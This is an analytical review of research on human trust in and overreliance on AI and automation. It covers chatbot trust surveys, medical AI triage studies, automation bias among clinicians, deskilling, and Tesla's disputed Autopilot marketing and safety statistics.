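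A third factor might explain both frequent use and trust. A programmer may use a chatbot every day because it suits her work, and trust it because her code runs. General enthusiasm for technology could also lead people both to use chatbots often and to trust them. In *CompanionSim*, frequent AI users gave the simulated chatbots higher trust ratings, which suggests that they differ from other people in their attitude to AI generally and not only in their experience of one product. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, and measure their trust before and after.

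Even if use does increase trust, frequent users' trust might be justified, since they have seen more answers than anyone else. Neither survey compared their trust with the accuracy of the answers they received, so the surveys can't show whether they trust chatbots too much.

In the Edinburgh study, students trusted ChatGPT least for finding sources, a task in which it was known to invent references. Yet trust in it for that task was more strongly related to overall trust than trust for any other task was. Bouyzourn and Birch suggest that students mistook confident output for accurate output, which would be overtrust. A simpler explanation is that most students had heard about the invented references, so only those who trusted ChatGPT with nearly everything also trusted it to find sources.

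### Following advice one doubts

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) observed what people did when a chatbot gave them bad advice. They asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a simulated Windows work laptop with the chatbot's help. The participants thought they were testing how useful the chatbot was. The five tasks were choosing a password, configuring a firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive and setting the screen lock.

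For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. The researchers then secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice. It recommended passwords of three or four letters, for example, and told people to turn off the screen lock. The order of the tasks varied, so different people received bad advice on different subjects.

The paper reports that participants followed the bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks, but it also reports that eight people followed all of it and four followed some, which implies 20 tasks. On either count, people followed the advice more than half the time, although the researchers judged that participants had distrusted the chatbot in 17 of the 28 tasks for which the paper reports their trust.

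Some participants followed advice they said they distrusted. One had no experience with firewalls and so carried out the firewall instructions despite having little confidence in them. Another disliked AI and said a chatbot could not be trusted to help an average person secure a computer, but opened two firewall ports on the chatbot's advice.

The study may undercount people who followed the chatbot's advice despite doubting it. When someone gave a middling trust rating, the researchers classified it as trust or distrust partly by whether the person had followed the advice, so a doubtful person who complied could be counted as trusting the chatbot.

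Participants also judged the advice by how well the chatbot guided them around Windows. When it correctly told them where to find a setting, they tended to trust it more, even if it was wrong about what the setting should be. One participant's trust rose from two to three out of five during the screen-lock task, apparently because the chatbot gave accurate directions to a setting that it wrongly told the participant to disable. When people couldn't find a button where the chatbot had said it would be, they trusted it less, even if its security advice was good.

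This is a small-scale example of inferring safety from usefulness. The participants could see whether a button was there but not whether an open port would let in an attacker, so they used the button's presence to judge the port's safety. Participants with some relevant knowledge did better. Most recognised that disabling the screen lock was a bad idea, but more people wrongly accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because several layers of defence sounded sensible.

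The setting made participants more likely to comply than they would be at home or in an office. They were instructed to complete the tasks using the chatbot's advice, they had no internet access, and a security hole in a simulated laptop could not hurt them. One said they trusted the chatbot "because I was told to use it". Some may have been cooperating with the experiment, like the people who followed a robot through a smoke-filled hallway. The study shows that people can rely on a chatbot while doubting it, but with only 15 participants it can't show how common this is.

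### Mistaken belief or reliance without belief

The largest survey suggests that most people do not consider AI safe, which is evidence against the idea that they simply mistake useful AI for safe AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on this study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which helped to fund it. The study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

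In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of respondents said they regularly used AI, and 54% were wary of trusting it. They had more faith in its technical ability than in its safety, security or effect on society. Gillespie and colleagues think this helps explain why people use AI for its practical benefits despite their concerns. Respondents could evidently tell usefulness from safety when asked about both.

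Their behaviour was less cautious than their opinions. Two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. More than three-quarters of students had felt unable to complete their work without AI. Tolsdorf and colleagues found a similar gap on a much smaller scale, with 41% of the Hesitant Skeptics using chatbots more than once a week.

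These figures don't prove that people rely on answers they disbelieve. "AI" in a survey may bring to mind surveillance, job losses or faked videos, and a person can distrust all of those while trusting the assistant on her phone. People may also use AI regularly for tasks where little is at stake. A sceptic who asks a chatbot for recipes every day is not acting against her beliefs. The people who were wary and the employees who didn't check may also be different people. In richer countries, trust was 39% and regular use 58%, compared with 57% and 80% in emerging economies, so trust and use do go together to some extent, at least across groups of countries.

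Chatbot users seem to believe some wrong answers and to rely on some answers they don't believe. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people were nearly as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. Lit and colleagues' participants sometimes acted on advice they thought was probably bad. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with labelled replies, an answer changed people's minds even when they said they trusted its source less.

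General distrust also doesn't help much in deciding which answers to doubt. A user may correctly believe that one answer in ten is wrong, but if he can't tell which one, he must either check every answer or risk relying on a wrong one. In Lee and See's terms, his trust is at the right level but has poor resolution. Checking everything would cancel much of the benefit of using a chatbot, so he will probably take the risk, and to an observer he will seem to rely on a system he says he doesn't trust.

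Deferring to a doubtful source can also be reasonable. Steyvers and colleagues' participants answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Their doubts did not help them because they had no better answer of their own. The participant who knew nothing about firewalls was in much the same position, whereas the man with the sore back can phone a pharmacist.

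All these studies concern advice, which a person still has to act on. A participant who doubted the chatbot's advice about the screen lock could leave the setting alone. An AI agent can act by itself, for example by sending email or making purchases through its user's accounts. Someone who gives an agent access to an email account makes the main decision once, at that point, and later doubts matter only if they look at what the agent is doing in time to stop it.

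Users would also get uneven feedback about an agent's mistakes. If it orders the wrong shoes, the user finds out when the parcel arrives, but they may never know if it overpaid or left an important point out of an email. To study trust in agents, researchers would need to ask people how much they trust the agent, and also record which permissions they grant it and how often they review its work.

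## Medical AI: deference by patients and clinicians

Patients usually can't judge a chatbot's medical advice. Doctors have the training to notice when advice is wrong, but experiments show that they defer to AI too, so lack of knowledge can't be the only cause. Experience often makes doctors less susceptible.

Automation bias is relying on a system instead of one's own judgment, and so following its wrong advice or missing what it failed to flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. A doctor makes an error of commission by starting an unnecessary treatment because the software recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

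Automation bias is related to the complacency seen in drivers, but it affects people's decisions as well as how much they check. A radiologist can study a scan carefully and still change a correct reading because the software disagrees.

Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. A doctor who treats an AI's advice as a complete list tends to miss whatever it leaves out.

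### Answers that patients cannot judge

Many people consult a chatbot before they consult a doctor. In a survey cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients, 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. By the time he reached hospital, where he stayed for three weeks, he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots. None repeated the mistake, but their answers had gaps that a reader would not see.

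For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Source of the answer | Share of ratings calling it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
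|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors on HealthTap | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People trusted the AI's "low accuracy" answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. Shekar and colleagues call this overtrust, but their own data make that conclusion less certain. The "low accuracy" group included answers that most of the physicians had rated "maybe" accurate, and those physicians knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated all the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors. The public may therefore have been right to rate the two about equally.

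People rated the AI's worse answers highly as well as its better ones, which is more worrying. But they were only imagining themselves as the patient, and the model, GPT-3, is long out of date.

### Why a good test score does not carry over

Even an assistant that can give the right answer may not help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

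Given the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was significantly better than these users at identifying conditions and about as good at choosing what to do.

Much of the loss occurred because people left out important facts. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more later.

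Doctors fill these gaps by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the accepted diagnosis in 66. The man with the sore back could get a sound answer about ibuprofen and still be harmed if he forgot to mention that he takes warfarin.

People also struggled to choose among the suggestions they received. The models' responses included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

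A medical exam tests neither of these steps, because the question already contains the relevant facts and the examiner reads the answer. In several of Bean and colleagues' comparisons, people using a model scored below 20%, while the model alone scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions. The researchers also replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients' results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

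Many participants ignored correct advice or never received it, so these failures are mostly not automation bias. But they matter for anyone who infers safety from a model's knowledge, because a patient's safety depends on what the patient and the model do together, and a test score describes only the model.

The trial took place in 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current models, which know more and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher test scores will help real users or only widen the gap.

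### Consumer health chatbots and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using the tool daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the first independent safety test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and asked ChatGPT Health to sort each into one of four levels of urgency, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". They also varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 answers.

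In 33 of the 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%), the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. All 64 answers responded to four descriptions of either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis and two other textbook emergencies, none of the tool's 128 answers recommended too little urgency, so a cautious user who tried it only on well-known emergencies would not have seen this kind of error.

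A suicide helpline banner appeared unpredictably. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared with all 16 answers when the description included only his symptoms, but with none of the 16 when the researchers added normal test results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% depends heavily on how the test was set up. Its prompt required a single-letter answer and ruled out clarifying questions. They gave the same emergencies to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

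With the original prompt, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten descriptions with a single letter, it was 21%. In every free-text answer counted as an error, the model had advised the patient to get medical care the same day. Many of these answers also included conditional advice, such as to go straight to the emergency department if a ketone test came back high. The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department.

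So 52% is a poor estimate of how many emergencies the tool misses in ordinary use. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored. Conditional advice is also safe only for a patient who can do the test and acts on the result.

More recent models still make such errors. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems in July 2026. Fifty of the questions described situations that required emergency care. Respiratory physicians judged the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

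| Chatbot | Too little urgency, emergency questions | Major safety errors, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22% | 10.0% |

Xiao and colleagues deliberately included many dangerous situations, so the last column overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter a major error. Each chatbot also received each question without any follow-up from the patient. These figures don't cover the models OpenAI and Google have released since July.

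### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

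| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions, so part of each gap in accuracy may come from the correct suggestions helping them. The study used an imaginary system and deliberately gave it a high error rate. But the radiologists had little reason to trust it so much, because even after ten correct suggestions in a row, the 95% upper bound on a system's error rate is about 26%.

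Experience protected readers more in a smaller study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings when working alone but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

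Wrong advice has also affected treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of all cases led to unnecessary drugs to control the heartbeat or prevent clots.

### Citations and misplaced confidence

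A doctor could guard against wrong advice by checking its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with CORA, an AI assistant that cites medical literature and here ran on Meta's Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

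The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Thirty-seven of them improved, and only one did worse.

The citations were a useful signal. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But when CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA, and in only two of 25 where they didn't.

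These numbers are small, and the experiment did not assign good or bad citations at random. Doctors who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources. Still, the result suggests that doctors can check an answer's sources and become more confident in a mistake.

The sources may also be poor. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes researchers who asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, about conditions for which private clinics promote stem-cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers. A patient who followed the link would find that the page matched the chatbot's answer.

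### Right on average, harmful in particular cases

In 219 of the 736 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these and the physician in 48. After seeing CORA's advice, the physicians gave the right answer in 141, which is 30 fewer than if they had always followed it.

If they had copied CORA every time, they would have been right in all 171, and their average accuracy would have risen. But they would also have given up all 48 of their own correct answers, instead of 17.

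Higher average accuracy alone doesn't justify deferring more to AI, because the average counts every error equally, and a missed melanoma is much worse than a misjudged rash. The people harmed are also different from the people helped. A patient whose doctor abandons a correct diagnosis because of the AI gains nothing from the improvement in other patients' care. If thousands of doctors defer to one system, they will all make its mistakes, whereas doctors working alone tend to make different ones.

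*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

Doctors can also defer too little. In the randomised study by Wu and colleagues, AI assistance improved physicians' plans, but the physicians often left out valuable suggestions from the model, GPT-5.4, and scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Plans that combined the physicians' ideas with the suggestions they left out would have scored higher than both the physicians and those AI systems. The physicians who used AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and many may therefore not have explored its advice.

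Access to a capable model doesn't always help physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own.

In real clinics, doctors may be less deferential than experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that assessed patients before they saw a specialist. If the specialists had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of specialists who received none, but a statistical test could not reliably tell the two sets apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor followed a wrong assessment, which are the cases that matter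 for safety.

### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects doctors while the AI is advising them, whereas loss of skill appears when they work without it. Doctors could lose skill even if the AI had never been wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Budzyń and colleagues, compared colonoscopies done without AI in Poland before and after clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the patients in the two periods were otherwise alike, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand after the clinics introduced AI.

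*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* treats the fall in doctors' detection rate without AI as a sign of possible deskilling. But comparing the periods before and after AI became available can't establish the cause. Doctors may have tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rate without AI even if nobody's skill had changed. They may also have formed a habit of waiting for the software to mark something, which they might lose after a few weeks without it.

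AI may also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the later, independent work of six doctors. Those who had trained with AI did better than those who had trained conventionally. A beginner may learn what an adenoma looks like from seeing the software mark hundreds of them, while an expert has less to learn this way and already has skills that could fade. With only six doctors, the difference could also reflect the individual doctors or their teachers.

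Any loss of skill would make automation bias more dangerous. In both the mammogram and aneurysm studies, the most experienced readers were the best at resisting wrong advice, and many of them had probably learned to read scans before AI was common. A radiologist who trains with AI from the start may work as many years without getting the same practice at disagreeing with it.

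## How developers profit from unwarranted trust

A company that sells an automated system earns more when customers trust the system, because they buy it, use it for more things and keep paying for it. The company collects this revenue even if the trust is unwarranted, and when the system fails, the harm often falls on the user or a stranger rather than the company.

The developer of the assistant that advised the man with the sore back could profit from his trust by making false claims, such as advertising the assistant as safer than a pharmacist without any evidence. It could also design the assistant to build trust by training it to give answers he enjoys, so that his confidence grows even if the answers get no better. Or it could notice that thousands of customers act on drug advice without checking it, and say nothing because they keep subscribing. Anyone can compare a claim with the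 facts, but it takes an experiment to show that a design inflates trust, and evidence of what the company knew to show that its silence was deliberate.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla's marketing is the best-documented case of disputed claims about an automated system. From May 2021, Tesla advertised features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Both were Level 2 systems and needed constant supervision.

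In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising over its product names, including Autopilot. Tesla answered that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and that the constitutional right to free speech protected them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). An administrative law judge sided with the DMV after a five-day hearing in 2025. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* quotes the ruling, which placed the names in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

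The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted the finding that both names were misleading and broke state law, but reduced the penalty. According to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" before the dealer licence was at risk. Tesla had already renamed its more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that Tesla had also dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and would keep its licences.

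heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla is suing the DMV to overturn the ruling, though Electrek calls the outcome a settlement. Tesla argues that the DMV never showed that any California consumer was confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that they need supervision.

Even if the name "Autopilot" is misleading, Tesla has some evidence that it misleads few drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. The name also can't fully explain why drivers trust these systems too much. In the IIHS survey of American owners, Autopilot users were less likely to be comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving than users of Super Cruise, which has a more modest name. But if 7% of the drivers of the two million cars Tesla recalled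 in 2023 thought their cars could drive themselves, that would be about 140,000 people, though German survey respondents may not resemble American owners.

### The Key Largo verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

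The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by Beth Bloom, a federal judge in southern Florida, records McGee's beliefs about the car. He testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that it was his job to react to stop signs. He also thought that if a parked car was ahead, his own "would stop and not hit it". Bloom wrote that a juror might see him as a captain who remained responsible for the voyage but thought his copilot largely capable of taking over.

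A warning that the car is not autonomous does not correct a belief like McGee's, because he already agreed with the warning. He was mistaken about one function, braking for a stationary vehicle. The owner's manual warned about that function, but he had not read it.

The source of McGee's belief is less clear. In 2016 Tesla told viewers of a partly staged video that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There is no evidence that McGee saw the video or heard Musk, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. He said he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

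Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car, because the victims had not themselves relied on anything Tesla said. The case went to trial on the car's design and warnings, so the verdict is not a finding that Tesla's advertising deceived anyone. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* identifies two complaints about the design: drivers could switch Autopilot on in places it was not built for, such as this road, and it did too little to make them pay attention. When McGee ignored its alerts, Autopilot gave him a "strikeout" and switched itself off, but he could get it back by shifting into park and then drive. He collected 23 strikeouts in three months, one of them on the final trip.

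In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla owing $42.6 million of it, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. According to Insurance Journal (2026), this was the first verdict by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

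Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation and ask the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive part to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief the same day, lists the appeal as pending. Tesla also says a pretrial agreement caps what it owes in total at about $172 million. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the plaintiffs read the agreement as capping punitive damages at a multiple of all the compensation, not only Tesla's share. On their reading, that cap would be about $387 million, so the award would stand.

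Even if the verdict survives, it gives carmakers a limited incentive to correct overtrust. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% responsible would have collected nothing. Tesla lost a large sum in this case because McGee's overtrust killed a bystander.

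### How "ten times safer" became three

Developers can imply that a car is safe through names and videos, or claim it directly with a statistic. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said on an earnings call that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. FSD, or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), costs $99 a month. The chair of Tesla's board repeated the claim in November, at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion.

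Reuters found a flaw in the figure in a May 2026 investigation, which Carrier Management carried in full. Tesla had counted only crashes in which its own cars' airbags inflated, but compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag.

Suppose that over some distance ordinary cars have ten crashes that need a tow truck, and airbags inflate in three of them. Over the same distance, Teslas using driver assistance have one crash in which airbags inflate. Tesla's method compares ten crashes with one, but a fair comparison would count only airbag crashes for both groups, which gives three and one.

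The federal data also included airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made a fair comparison. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, made one for Reuters and found that Teslas using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving travelled about three times as far between airbag crashes as the average vehicle. Two other researchers checked his calculations.

Tesla changed its method in November 2025 to leave out Autopilot, and it now says Full Self-Driving is seven times safer. But it still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. If the correction for that mismatch is about the same size, Full Self-Driving would be roughly two times safer, not seven.

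### Why three is not a safety estimate

Benedetti warned that his result does not mean the system is three times safer than a human driver, because the two groups of cars differ in other ways. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle. Newer cars of almost every make have automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes without self-driving software. Tesla's own data also show that drivers use Full Self-Driving mostly on highways, where cars crash much less often per mile than on city streets.

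Those two differences could produce most of a threefold gap on their own. Suppose cars have one airbag crash per million miles on highways and three in cities, and the average car does half its miles on each. It will have two crashes per million miles. Suppose also that a driver-assistance system prevents no crashes, but people use it on highways for 90% of its miles. Its rate will be 1.2 crashes per million miles. If the cars that have it are also 40% less likely to crash because they are newer, the rate falls to 0.72, and the useless system looks 2.8 times safer than the average car. These rates are invented, so they don't show that Full Self-Driving is useless, but they do show that a system with no benefit could produce a roughly threefold gap.

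Tesla also counts a crash only if the system was on at impact or had switched off within the previous five seconds, while the federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a car heading into trouble and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash. Thirty seconds may be too long for measuring what the software causes, since the driver can make mistakes in that time. But nobody outside Tesla can tell how much the shorter window matters without knowing how many crashes happen between five and 30 seconds after the system switches off.

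Tesla may never receive data on some crashes. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators note that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data. They asked NHTSA to require companies to report how far their vehicles travel and how they arrived at any public safety claim. NHTSA currently requires neither. When Reuters asked about Tesla's figures, NHTSA referred the question to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, which has taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

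Even if Tesla corrected everything else, its crash rate would still measure the car and driver together, because a human supervises Full Self-Driving and takes over when it goes wrong. Drivers can also switch it off in traffic they don't trust it to handle. The crash rate therefore doesn't show how the car would do alone or with a less attentive driver. Yet at the November meeting, Musk said Tesla might soon let people text while driving, citing its safety statistics as the basis. If drivers pay less attention because of those statistics, they remove one of the reasons the crash rate is low.

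### Waymo's method and Tesla's defence

Waymo also has a commercial interest in appearing safe, but it compares its cars with human drivers in a way that avoids most of these problems.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | A human driving with Full Self-Driving | A car with no driver |
| Whom it compares this with | All vehicles in the United States | Human-driven vehicles in the same cities, adjusted for type of road and neighbourhood |
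| Which crashes it counts | Airbag crashes for Tesla, tow-away crashes for everyone else | The same kind for both, such as airbag or serious-injury crashes |
| What it publishes | Headline figures | Peer-reviewed papers with outside researchers, including the data's shortcomings |

A reader can still dispute Waymo's adjustments, but only because Waymo publishes them. Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret.

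Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. Its website says that Full Self-Driving needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, and an on-screen message reminds drivers to keep their hands on the wheel whenever they switch on automatic steering. In December 2025 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, read Tesla's statements generously when it rejected a suit by investors who said the company had misled them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the judges understood Musk to have said that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it. That claim is closer to what Tesla's data could in principle show, but the case did not test the statistics, and Taneja's claim was about "a car" rather than a driver using the technology.

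In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving and is now seeking clearance for it across the European Union. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* links to an earlier Carscoops report that RDW called Full Self-Driving the safest system in the test. RDW's assessment is better evidence for Tesla than the company's own headline figures, since RDW does not sell cars, but it doesn't make those figures right. Shortly after the approval, a Tesla manager wrote to Swedish regulators that the system could save 32,000 lives. That estimate is based on replacing every vehicle in America, including motorcycles and freight trucks, with a Tesla using the system. Sweden's transport agency replied that it would "look behind headline figures".

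### Demonstrations that overstate ability

Companies can also mislead people by showing them a system that works. Former employees told Reuters that staff tested Tesla's "Cybercab" prototypes every night for weeks at the film studio where the company presented them in October 2024. Workers spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and road lines on video of the route. They did similar work for months before Tesla launched robotaxis in a small part of Austin, Texas. Meanwhile, Musk described the technology as a general solution that needed no detailed local maps.

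Careful preparation is normal. Waymo maps cities before it operates in them, but it tells people that it does. The guests at the studio saw about twenty cars drive without mistakes and had reason to think the same software could manage an unfamiliar street. That inference depended on the route being ordinary, but Tesla had spent weeks specially preparing it.

The employees who trained the software had the opposite impression, and seven of them said they would not trust it to drive them. Their view may be distorted too, because they reviewed clips that included many failures and did not see the millions of uneventful miles in between. A satisfied owner sees almost nothing but successes, and only Tesla has data on both the failures and the miles driven.

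### Training on approval

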